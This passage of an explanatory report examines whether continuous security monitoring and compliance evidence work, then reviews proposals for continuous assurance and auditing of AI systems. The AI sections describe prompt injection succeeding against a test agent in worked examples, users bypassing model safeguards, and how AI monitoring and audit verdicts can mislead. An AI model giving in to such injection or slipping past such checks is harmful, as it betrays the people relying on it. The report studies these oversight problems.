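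More recent results are worse. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of listed flaws in 2025. The finding covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* adds that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so the surge cannot explain the decline.

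Qualys, which sells scanning software, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of the recorded cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. He blames the number of cases, which rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and concludes that manual repair has reached its limit and companies need automated repair. Qualys has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its own data show an improvement over the whole period, since 45% of cases (31 million of 68.7 million) were still open after 28 days in the first year. The number of cases also depends on how many customers Qualys has and how long CISA's list is, so the increase greatly overstates the growth in work for any one company.

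It would be easy to take two of the published medians and announce a trend, but they measure different things:

| Source | What it timed | Median |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), citing a vendor's data on almost 300 companies | All flaws, from discovery to repair | 100 days |
| Edwards | Listed flaws on internet-facing machines | 174 days |
| Verizon, 2025 data | Listed flaws, from detection to a full fix | 43 days |
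| Abbasi | Cases of listed flaws, from detection to closure | 9 days |

The last two figures can both be right. A company that patches most of its computers within nine days may need another month to patch the last few, and an intruder can get in through any one of those.

Faster repair also helps only if flaws are fixed before attackers exploit them. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) puts the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation at about 550 days for 2019 to 2021, and at three to 11 days for 2024 to 2026. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because the data end on 1 July 2026 and omit recent flaws exploited after that date, which would have longer times to exploitation. But even if the true recent median is several times higher, a typical repair time of 43 days leaves attackers plenty of opportunity.

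### Predicting breaches from outside

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), the best-known test of whether posture predicts breaches, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues used only data that an outsider could collect. They measured five kinds of misconfiguration, such as websites with untrusted security certificates and mail servers that forward messages for anyone. They also counted how many of each organisation's IP addresses appeared each day on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other networks, and used these counts to work out how long each organisation's bad periods lasted and how often they recurred.

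This gave 258 measurements per organisation. The researchers fed them to a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their answers. They trained it on earlier incidents and tested whether it could predict later ones, using more than 1,000 incidents from August 2013 to December 2014. At one cut-off, it flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to report an incident and 10% of those that did not.

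How useful that is depends on how common incidents are. These are the results for 100,000 organisations at three invented incident rates:

| Organisations with an incident | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged organisation has an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |

If incidents are rare, a manager whose company appears on the list has little reason to panic. An insurer can still use the list to charge flagged organisations more, because they are many times as likely to have an incident as the rest.

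Misconfigurations are the part of the data closest to posture monitoring. They added useful information to the other measurements, but when Liu and colleagues tested each group alone, misconfigurations were the weakest predictor and the duration and frequency of bad periods were the strongest. The researchers suggest that duration and frequency reflect how well staff respond to trouble, which changes slowly. If so, how quickly a company closes its findings may be more informative than how many it has on a given day.

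The comparison was also easier than it sounds. The researchers drew the organisations without incidents at random from about 2.9 million holders of internet addresses, many of them presumably tiny. The incidents came from public reports, which cover well-known victims more often, so the program may partly have been predicting whose breaches make the news. The study also misidentified some victims. After somebody defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, it counted the hosting company's whole network as the victim. Two of the researchers were also affiliated with QuadMetrics, a start-up that sold this kind of prediction.

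### Security ratings and insurance claims

Ratings companies such as Bitsight sell a similar service. They scan organisations from outside and give each a score, like a credit score. Buyers use the scores to screen suppliers, and insurers use them to set premiums. Rated companies objected that the raters marked them down for machines they did not own, and in 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published principles that included a right to dispute a score.

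In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan and Bitsight compared the security data of about 365,000 organisations with Marsh McLennan's records of cyber incidents. They found statistically significant correlations between incidents and 14 of Bitsight's measures, including the overall rating. Both firms do business in this market. In a sample that large, even a very weak relationship is statistically significant, so a buyer needs to know how much a better rating lowers the odds of an incident.

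The insurer Coalition reported that customers with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as those without one. Claims are better evidence than news reports because every policyholder has a financial reason to file them, but they leave out uninsured firms and losses too small to claim for. The companies with the firewall may also have been larger or had older networks, in which case replacing it would cut their risk by less than the figure implies. Coalition also sells security services, so it gains when customers worry about their equipment.

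### Compliance and breaches in hospitals

Predicting breaches from an organisation's security posture does not show that changing the posture would change its risk. The closest attempts to test this are studies of American hospitals, which must by law disclose breaches of patient data and for which detailed records of security spending exist.

Because compliance may affect breaches and breaches may damage compliance, Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, estimated both effects together to separate them, using data from 243 hospitals. Compliance improved actual security in hospitals with less mature security operations but made no difference in those with mature ones. The study measured compliance by the hospitals' own perception of it, which is a soft measure. The result still fits the argument certification's defenders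 made about a common minimum, that a checklist mainly helps hospitals that have neglected the basics.

Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes a later study by the same researchers, which followed 2,386 hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, the study used data from 2005 to 2009 and a Cox model, which estimates how different characteristics raise or lower the chance of a failure at any given time. Managers who buy security early probably run their hospitals carefully in other ways too, so early investment may not fully explain the lower failure rates.

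*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) had a stronger design. It studied a federal program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records if they attested to meeting certain standards, including a review of security risks. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how their breaches changed. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental leaks by staff rose and later fell, perhaps because the hospitals had become better at noticing them. Malicious breaches by insiders were not linked to attestation.

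None of these studies measured continuous monitoring, and it seems no comparably careful study has. Researchers who tried to measure it with ordinary company data would face two problems that simple arithmetic can illustrate.

Differences in firm size can distort comparisons of breach rates between firms that monitor continuously and firms that don't. Suppose 20% of large firms and 5% of small firms suffer a breach each year, whether or not they monitor. If 80 of 100 large firms monitor but only 20 of 100 small ones do, 17 of the 100 firms that monitor will suffer a breach, compared with 8 of the 100 that don't. Monitoring would then seem to double the risk even though it had no effect.

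Detection also distorts comparisons between firms with and without monitoring. Suppose monitoring cuts breaches from ten to eight per 100 firms, but raises the share that firms notice from 50% to 90%. Recorded breaches then rise from five to about seven, even though actual breaches fell. Budgets distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because a firm that can afford good monitoring can usually afford good administrators and backups too.

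### The computer nobody had listed

If monitoring does reduce breaches on average, it can still fail in particular cases, and the failures follow a few patterns.

In April 2018 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory discovered an intruder who had entered its network through a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, that someone had connected without authorization. He stayed for about ten months and took roughly 500 megabytes of data. NASA's Inspector General found that administrators were supposed to register every device in the laboratory's inventory. One administrator said he did not always do so because the inventory's update function sometimes failed and he later forgot.

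A scan of every registered machine would have missed the Raspberry Pi, which was not registered. NIST's test for unauthorized devices might have caught it. But if administrators often forget to register legitimate machines, the test flags those too, and nobody notices one more unknown device.

### The warning that 400 people received

On 8 March 2017, Homeland Security warned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building web applications. The next day the security team at Equifax, a credit reporting company, emailed the warning to more than 400 employees. Company policy gave them 48 hours to install the patch. The developer who looked after the website for disputing credit records was not on the mailing list. His manager was, but did not forward the message. A scan the following week failed to find the flaw, and in May attackers used the flaw to get in. They took personal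 data on about 147 million people.

Equifax already knew it was slow to fix vulnerabilities, because an internal audit in 2015 had found a backlog of about 8,500 that were overdue. No one had noticed that a device for inspecting network traffic had stopped reading encrypted traffic when its security certificate expired many months earlier. Staff replaced the certificate at the end of July and saw the attack almost at once.

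As at Target, more data would not have helped much, since the company already had a warning, a policy and a deadline. It lacked a reliable record of who was responsible for each application and an alarm for when a sensor stopped reporting. FedRAMP's rule on failed checks would now require a cloud provider to have such an alarm.

### When the monitoring software is the problem

Monitoring tools need wide access to the machines they watch, which makes them attractive to attackers and dangerous when they malfunction.

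SolarWinds made Orion, software that thousands of organisations used to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence officers got into the company's systems and added a backdoor to Orion's updates. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds signed these updates as genuine and released them, and as many as 18,000 customers installed one. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including Homeland Security, which ran the government's monitoring program.

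A posture check that Orion was up to date would have passed on machines that had the malicious version, and customers who were slow to update were safer. The security company FireEye uncovered the attack in December after investigating an unfamiliar phone registered as an employee's second login factor. CISA then ordered agencies to disconnect Orion, so they lost a monitoring tool just as they needed to find out what the intruders had done.

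On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. Falcon runs deep inside Windows and checks for signs of intrusion. The update was a file of new detection rules that referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had failed. Many needed manual repair. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

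Falcon is mainly an intrusion detection product, but posture tools that install an agent with similar privileges carry the same risk. An organisation can reduce it by giving tools read-only access to settings and by trying updates on a few machines first. CrowdStrike had tested new versions of its software this way, but it only began testing new rules this way after the outage. But a tool with read-only access cannot repair an exposed folder by itself, and a delayed update leaves machines without the newest detection rules for longer.

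### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software for automating compliance. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused the company of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In *Delve*, the whistleblower, writing as DeepDelver, published what they described as leaked customer reports and said the company hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. A passage quoted by The American Bazaar alleges "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened". It also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that willing audit firms approved them.

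Delve denied the accusations, saying that it supplied software and document templates and that independent auditors issued the final reports. The accusers are anonymous and say they were disappointed with Delve's service, so they are not neutral, but others can examine the documents they published. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the investment program that had backed Delve, asked it to leave in early April. Captain Compliance sells compliance services, and its account relies on a leaked message. The departure would not prove that the evidence was false either, because the same account links it to a separate dispute about copied software.

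If the allegations are true, Delve's customers may be the main losers. IANS warns that legal liability could rest with the companies that relied on the certificates. Those companies would have told their own customers that controls existed when they did not.

The dispute shows why a buyer has to know where automated evidence comes from. An item on a dashboard can turn green because a program read a storage setting from a cloud provider or because a program filled in a template, and only the setting is evidence about the storage. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that buyers should ask whether a supplier does what its SOC 2 report claims, instead of whether it has one. Even a Type II report doesn't help buyers answer that question if someone wrote the auditor's conclusion before the tests.

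### Michael Power and rituals of verification

Critics of auditing made a broader version of this complaint long before compliance software existed. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, tried to explain why auditing had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities. Governments wanted to control services they no longer ran directly, and accounting firms gained new work. Power argued that demand for audits grew without much evidence that they worked.

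He argues first that what an audit produces is hard to observe. A clean audit of a sound organisation looks much like a clean audit of an unsound one until something goes wrong. People then usually blame the particular auditor or ask for stricter audits, so failures seldom count against auditing itself. Because inspecting everything is too expensive, auditors tend to examine an organisation's system of internal control, and the organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit. The result can be a ritual that reassures outsiders but gives them little information about the work.

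Power described two ways auditing can go wrong, which he called decoupling and colonization. In decoupling, an organisation may assign a few people to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In colonization, the audit may change the work itself, so that staff neglect whatever the auditors do not examine. The federal certification binders are a good example of decoupling, and the security staff who became report-writers come close to colonization.

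Power's argument is mainly conceptual, and he did not measure how often audits become rituals. Some evidence from hospitals supports him. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguished hospitals that adopted security technology substantively from those that adopted it symbolically, to satisfy outside pressure. They found that symbolic adoption made the technology less effective at preventing breaches, and that using more of it did not by itself reduce breaches. But researchers cannot observe a hospital's motives, so they have to infer them from characteristics that may affect breaches for other reasons.

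A dashboard avoids part of Power's criticism. A scanner inspects the server itself, while the old assessor often inspected a description of it, and a scan can cover every machine with little extra work. But officials rarely look at the servers either. They look at a score that depends on decisions about which machines to scan, which tests to run and which exceptions to allow. An assessor who checks only that the dashboard exists and that someone updates it is once again auditing the system of control. Decoupling can also occur if the dashboard satisfies the authorizing official but the administrators take their priorities from elsewhere.

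### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, later gave the idea its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

A rough formula shows how this applies to a count of vulnerabilities:

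recorded findings = actual faults × scan coverage × share of faults the scanner recognises

With 1,000 faults, 90% coverage and a scanner that recognises 80% of faults, a dashboard records 720 findings. A manager who must halve this number can have his staff repair 500 faults, or he can let coverage fall to 45% and repair nothing. Either way, the dashboard records 360 findings. Before anyone set a target, a low count probably indicated a careful team, because nobody had a reason to lower it in any other way. The measure can also degrade without anyone cheating, as iPost's missed scans and changing grading curve showed.

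But Strathern's version is too strong for patching, because installing a patch makes a machine safer even if the administrator does it only for the grade. A target does less damage when the easiest way to meet it is to do something useful. The gap between federal agencies and other organisations in meeting CISA's deadlines suggests that the deadlines did some good.

Goodhart did not have to consider attackers, who can study the measure too. If defenders repair only the flaws that a public system ranks highly, attackers gain by using the others. *Certifying Ghosts* reports results consistent with this. Among exploited flaws published after 2021, those that EPSS rated most likely to be exploited took slightly longer to exploit, and 42% of the flaws exploited within a day had scored below 10%. The reason may simply be that EPSS relies on signs such as published attack code, and a flaw has few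 of them on its first day. The correlation was also weak, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### Random checks, simulated attacks and counts of breaches

People who run monitoring programs have three main replies to these criticisms, and each covers a different gap.

The cheapest way to test a dashboard's results is to check a random sample by hand. If 5% of its green results are false, an assessor who examines 59 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If only 1% are false, the assessor needs about 300. Managers cannot prepare for the check because they do not know which machines it will cover. But a sample drawn from the inventory will never include a computer that is missing from it, like NASA's Raspberry Pi, so the assessor should draw some of the sample from another source, such as purchase records or a walk through the building.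 Someone other than the supplier or its software vendor should choose the assessor, or the sample will offer little protection against the kind of arrangement Delve's accusers describe.

A simulated attack tests whether the controls work together. In one such test in 2023, a CISA team broke into a federal civilian agency through an unpatched web server and stayed undetected for about five months. CISA told a few trusted contacts at the agency about the flaw soon after the team got in, but the agency still took more than two weeks to install the patch. The agency was subject to the catalogue's deadlines and was among those the CDM program serves. A dashboard could have shown the missing patch, but it could not have shown that the agency's defenders would miss the intruders.

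Simulated attacks are expensive, and a successful one proves only that a particular route was open. A failed one is harder to interpret, since the testers may have lacked time or skill. Goodhart's law also applies to these tests, because an executive whose bonus depends on passing has a reason to exclude the oldest systems.

Counting breaches and losses is the most direct way to test whether monitoring works, but serious breaches are too rare for most organisations to learn from their own. If 2% of firms suffer one each year and monitoring halves that rate, a study would need to follow about 2,300 firms with monitoring and as many without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single company is far too small a sample, and so is the whole civilian government, with its hundred or so agencies. Researchers would also need victims to report breaches consistently, and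 Liu and colleagues already considered the lack of such reporting the main obstacle in 2015.

An insurer could test whether continuous monitoring prevents breaches by offering it free to a random half of its policyholders. The firms in both groups would then be similar in size and budget, and an insurer already has thousands of policyholders whose claims it records by the same rules. Comparing the cost of those claims would also reduce the problem of undetected breaches, because a firm notices stolen money or a locked network whether or not it monitors its settings. The government could learn something by having some agencies adopt a rule a year before others, if it measured successful intrusions found by outside testers instead of waiting for rare disasters. CISA's 2026 directive gave every civilian agency the same start date, so there is no later group to compare.

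## Proposals for continuous assurance of AI systems

AI assurance has even less evidence of this kind. Most of it still consists of tests that developers run before releasing a model, and lawmakers have only begun to require outside audits. Several research groups have proposed ways to keep assurance evidence current between these tests and audits, and one explicitly copies its approach from security.

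### What developers have to report now

When a company releases a large AI model, it usually publishes a model card or system card, which describes the model's safeguards and the results of tests of, for example, whether the model can help someone write malicious software. These results apply to the model as it was before release. The developer may later retrain it, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

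California, New York and the European Union generally rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first of the three to require independent audits.

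The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

| What the developer must do | When |
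|---|---|
| Publish a report that summarises its risk assessments of a model | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
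| Review its written safety framework | At least once a year |
| Hire an independent auditor | Every year from 2028 |

The auditor has to judge whether the company substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. But the company writes that framework and sets the thresholds in it, so it could pass the audit with thresholds that are too lax. The company also explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. GSA's staff have similar discretion when they decide whether a change to a server is significant.

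Under the half-interval rule, a yearly audit would find a breach of the framework after six months on average, and the developer then has another 30 days to publish the auditor's report. The summaries come every three months, but the developer writes them itself.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, provides for more checks between releases. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to monitor their models after release and to run lighter tests at trigger points that they define, such as a certain date or an increase in computing power. They must update a model's risk report if they have reason to think that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. For their most capable models on the market, they must also update it at least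 every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. The developer still produces most of the evidence, and six months is a long time for software that may change every week.

### From a regulation to a verdict

In February 2026, Lupo and colleagues proposed Trustworthy AI Posture, a method meant to fill these gaps. They are especially concerned about AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. A company may run hundreds of agents, some for only a few seconds each, so an auditor with a checklist could not review them all.

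Suppose the invoice company has an agent that answers customers' questions about their bills. The method would take the company through these steps:

1. A privacy regulation requires the company to protect customers' data.
2. The board turns this into a claim that it will answer for, such as "the agent shows customers only their own invoices".
3. Risk managers list what could make the claim false. The agent might have access to too many records, or a customer might trick it with a cleverly worded request, which is called prompt injection.
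4. Engineers put controls in place, such as a permission check and a filter.
5. Testing tools record whether each control succeeded or failed, and when.
6. The audit step compares the success rates with thresholds that reflect how much risk the board will accept.
7. The result goes back to the board, which can change the rules, order repairs or withdraw the agent.

The claim is the root of a tree. Objectives and risks branch off from it, and each branch ends in a test. A program works up from the tests, and at each branching point it takes a weighted average of the scores below and compares the result with a threshold. Because the calculation is the same at every level, the company can add a branch without rewriting the program, and can replace an Australian rule with a European one by changing the claims and thresholds.

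Lupo and colleagues want to combine results further, from a single claim to a system, then an organisation, and eventually a regulator's view of an industry. A company-wide result could hide one agent that is leaking invoices, a problem similar to that with iPost's site averages.

### A passing average with a failed branch

In the February version, each branch either passed or failed, and the claim as a whole got a green, amber or red rating. In a follow-up that September, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, gave the method four possible results and let an organisation mark some branches as mandatory. These are invented figures for the invoice agent:

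| Branch | Weight | Success rate | Branch threshold | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the logged-in customer's records | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Resists prompt injection (mandatory) | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Logs every answer | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| **Whole claim** | 1.0 | | 0.90 | **0.93** |

The average of 0.93 is above the claim's threshold of 0.90, but the agent gave in to one injection attempt in five. Each of the four results would follow from slightly different circumstances:

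- **Fail:** This is the result for the table as it stands, because a mandatory branch missed its threshold. A claim also fails if its average is too low.
- **Pass with exceptions:** The claim would get this result if resistance to prompt injection were not mandatory.
- **Pass:** The claim would pass if the agent resisted at least 90% of the attempts.
- **Inconclusive:** This would be the result if required evidence were missing, out of date or from a different version of the model.

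An "exception" here is a failed branch that the program records automatically, not a person's decision to accept it. A manager who reads "pass with exceptions" could easily assume that a colleague has looked at the failure and accepted it.

The choice of mandatory branches matters more than the exact weights. Without the mandatory setting, 30% of injection attempts could succeed and the average would still reach 0.90. If all three branches were mandatory, the average would be redundant, because an agent that met every branch threshold would score at least 0.90 overall. The weights therefore affect the result only where the company is willing to let a branch fail.

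The "inconclusive" result fixes a fault in iPost, where missing data could improve a score. But the company's policy determines whether the agent stays switched off until the evidence arrives or runs under a recorded exception. A company in a hurry will be tempted to allow the exception. If the program applies the rules in the order the follow-up lists them, it checks for missing evidence before it checks for failures. Losing the logs could then turn a known failure into an inconclusive result, and the agent might go back into service.

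### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

Lupo and colleagues illustrate the February version with a fictitious Australian firm of 2,000 staff. The firm is trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and its own agent, PolicyHelper. The board claims that the two tools protect data and resist manipulation.

| Test | Score | Weight within branch |
|---|---|---|
| **Data leakage (60% of the total)** | **0.85** | |
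| Files carry sensitivity labels | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Rules stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Logs capture Copilot's interactions | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Controls limit the use of outside AI services | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Manipulation and abuse (40% of the total)** | **0.77** | |
| The agent resists simulated prompt injection | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Software blocks abusive requests as they arrive | 0.80 | 0.30 |
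| Users need a second login factor and an approved device | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The threshold was 0.80 for each branch and for the claim. The data branch passed with 0.85 and the manipulation branch failed with 0.77, but the overall score was 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.818. The verdict was therefore "Green with Exceptions", although three of the ten simulated attacks had succeeded. The problem was not hidden, because the failed branch triggered a duty to repair the agent, but executives who see a green light may treat it as less urgent than it is.

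Ten attacks are also too few to support a score with three decimal places. If three in ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. With the other scores unchanged, the overall score would then lie between about 0.75 and 0.86, so chance alone could put the firm above or below its threshold. Lupo and colleagues recognise that their calculation omits uncertainty and suggest adding it in future work.

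They compare the overall score to a supermarket bill, which totals many different items, but everything on a bill is priced in the same currency. The Copilot tests measure shares of different things, such as files with labels and attacks that the agent resisted. An unlabeled file and a successful attack each count as one failure in their own test, and only the weights reflect the difference in harm. The firm has to choose those weights, and the case gives no data to derive them from.

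Another problem is that the board's claim leaves out part of the Australian guideline behind it. Under the guideline, organisations should protect AI systems and manage the quality and provenance of their data. The claim covers only data protection and resistance to manipulation, and none of the seven tests checks whether the data are accurate or where they came from. The firm could therefore get a perfect score without managing data quality or provenance. A person who compared the claim with the guideline would notice the gap, but the program would not, because it starts from the claim.

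All seven tests also rely on Microsoft's own tools. The tools may be very good, but Microsoft is then supplying both the product and the means of checking it. Lupo and colleagues say that their method combines the evidence it receives and does not verify the tools that produced it. If a program had filled in the test results from a template, as Delve's accusers allege, the tree would produce an equally precise score.

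### How thirteen other frameworks scored

To show that the method was needed, Lupo and colleagues reviewed existing ways of auditing AI. They screened 19,069 records, read 124 in full and kept 13 frameworks. They then rated each framework from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit, using 22 yes-or-no questions. A framework at level 1 relies on documents, and at level 3 some of the evidence is machine-readable. Level 4, which they call "posture-ready", requires reusable rules, a continuous supply of evidence and a formula that turns the evidence into a result.

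| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SMACTR, a method for internal audits | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| capAI, for checks under the EU's AI Act | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hybrid-DLT, which keeps records on a blockchain | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Trustworthy AI Posture | 4 | 4 | 4 |

*Four of the thirteen frameworks, with the proposed one for comparison.*

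None of the thirteen reached level 4 in all three areas, but Trustworthy AI Posture did. Its developers also designed the scale and did the scoring, and level 4 closely describes what they set out to build, so this result was almost inevitable. They acknowledge the possible bias but say that strict rules limited it, such as giving credit only for a concrete template or specification, not general advice.

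Those rules probably account for some of the gap. If a framework scores poorly on governance or operations, its audit score cannot exceed 2, and none of the thirteen scored higher than that. The paper also inconsistently groups SMACTR with the audit-heavy frameworks in the text but with the principle-heavy ones in the results table. Independent raters using the same questions would show how much the scores depend on judgement.

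The comparison still makes a fairly convincing case that most published AI audit methods rely on people reading documents, and that the more automated ones seldom define an acceptable result. It does not show that a level 4 framework finds more problems than a level 2 one. SMACTR's auditors might notice that a company should not build a product at all, but that would not raise SMACTR's level on the scale.

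### The September 2026 follow-up

Lupo and colleagues left a working program for future work in their first paper. For the follow-up, a partly different team built one and tested it on RepoAudit, an AI tool that looks for bugs in software. A company might use such a tool to decide whether a programmer's changes can go into a product. The company then needs to know whether it can still rely on the tool, since the supplier of the tool's language model may replace the model without changing its name.

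The researchers ran RepoAudit 80 times on a small practice problem, 40 times with each of two OpenAI models, and kept the results as evidence. The problem involved one kind of bug, in which code tries to use a value that does not exist. They then tested whether their program responded correctly to a change in policy or model. When they applied a stricter policy to the same evidence, the verdict changed from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". When they switched to the other model, the program rejected the old evidence and returned "inconclusive".

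After a policy change, the program recomputed one verdict in at most 1.1 milliseconds. It updated 1,000 contexts, each representing a separate place where a company relies on a verdict, in at most 1.62 seconds. The researchers had set a limit of five seconds beforehand. With eight processes instead of one, the longest update of all 1,000 contexts took about a third of a second.

These times cover only the calculation, mostly averages and comparisons, and exclude the time RepoAudit needs to examine software and the language model needs to respond. The 1,000 contexts were copies of one set of evidence, and everything ran on a single computer. The paper acknowledges these limits and says that the researchers did not test how accurately RepoAudit finds bugs, so the experiment measured how fast the program reaches a verdict, not whether the verdicts were right.

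After a change of policy, the company already has the evidence it needs and can reach a new verdict almost at once. After a change of model, it can only return "inconclusive" until it runs the tool again to find out whether the new model is any good. If the model changes often, the work of running new tests will limit continuous assurance far more than the speed of calculating a verdict, which was probably never the main obstacle.

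Testing Trustworthy AI Posture's verdicts would require software with known bugs. Researchers could plant bugs in a few hundred programs, use Trustworthy AI Posture to assess several AI auditing tools, and see whether the tools that passed found more bugs than those that failed. They could also deliberately weaken a tool and count the runs before its verdict changed.

### Audits that lapse when something changes

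*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) keeps human auditors at the centre. It calls for independent experts with access to confidential information to examine whole companies, including how they make safety decisions and use unreleased models internally. Brundage and colleagues come from more than two dozen organisations, some of which test or insure AI systems. These organisations could gain work if audits became common, but they also know better than most what an audit requires.

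They propose that auditors review each part of a company as often as that part changes:

| How it changes | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Governance, safety culture | Thorough assessment once or twice a year |
| At identifiable moments | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | Review after each event |
| All the time | Model behaviour, settings, how people use the model | Automated monitoring that raises alerts |

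NIST follows the same reasoning when it advises checking volatile controls more often. FedRAMP's newer process also combines frequent automated checks with a yearly assessment. The audit Illinois requires fits only the first row.

Auditors would also list the conditions on which their conclusion depends, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would automatically lapse or drop to a lower grade until someone had reviewed the change. Buyers could then tell whether an earlier report still applied.

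A material change is hard to define, and Brundage and colleagues admit there is no consensus on a definition for AI. Suppose a developer changes its model or safeguards every six weeks and each review takes two weeks. The certificate is suspended a third of the time if every change counts as material, and about 8% of the time if only one in four does. Customers may learn to ignore a certificate that is often suspended, while developers have an interest in a narrow definition. Several small changes could also add up to a large one without any of them counting as material.

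Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. A company could update its evidence every hour and still be at this level if the auditor had to take the data on trust. The second level gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to achieve the top two levels.

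They also want to replace the practice of companies choosing and paying their own auditors, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Illinois kept this practice, but it bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the result. An auditor may still worry about whether it will be hired again. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited six AI developers of equal size would get about 17% from each, so every client would exceed both limits unless the firm also had other work.

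### Pairing each danger with a safeguard

Neither of these designs specifies how strong a safeguard needs to be. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, try to work this out from the harm society is willing to risk. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that also assesses developers' safety policies, and they criticise those policies for rarely stating a tolerable level of risk.

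Some proposals for continuous assurance use two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures the danger, usually by testing what the model can do. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, for example by counting how often users bypass it each month. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the corresponding control threshold. If they cannot, development must stop until they can.

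Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking problems for AI models. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must meet a defined level of security against theft of the model, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

A simplified calculation shows how the thresholds depend on each other. For small risks, the yearly chance of a disaster is roughly:

serious attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × chance that such an attempt succeeds

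Suppose criminals make four serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and each attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the safeguards can let through at most one attempt in 20, since 4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.01. If a more capable model raises that chance to 20%, they can let through only one in 80. Safeguards that were just adequate for the old model would then allow four times the tolerable risk.

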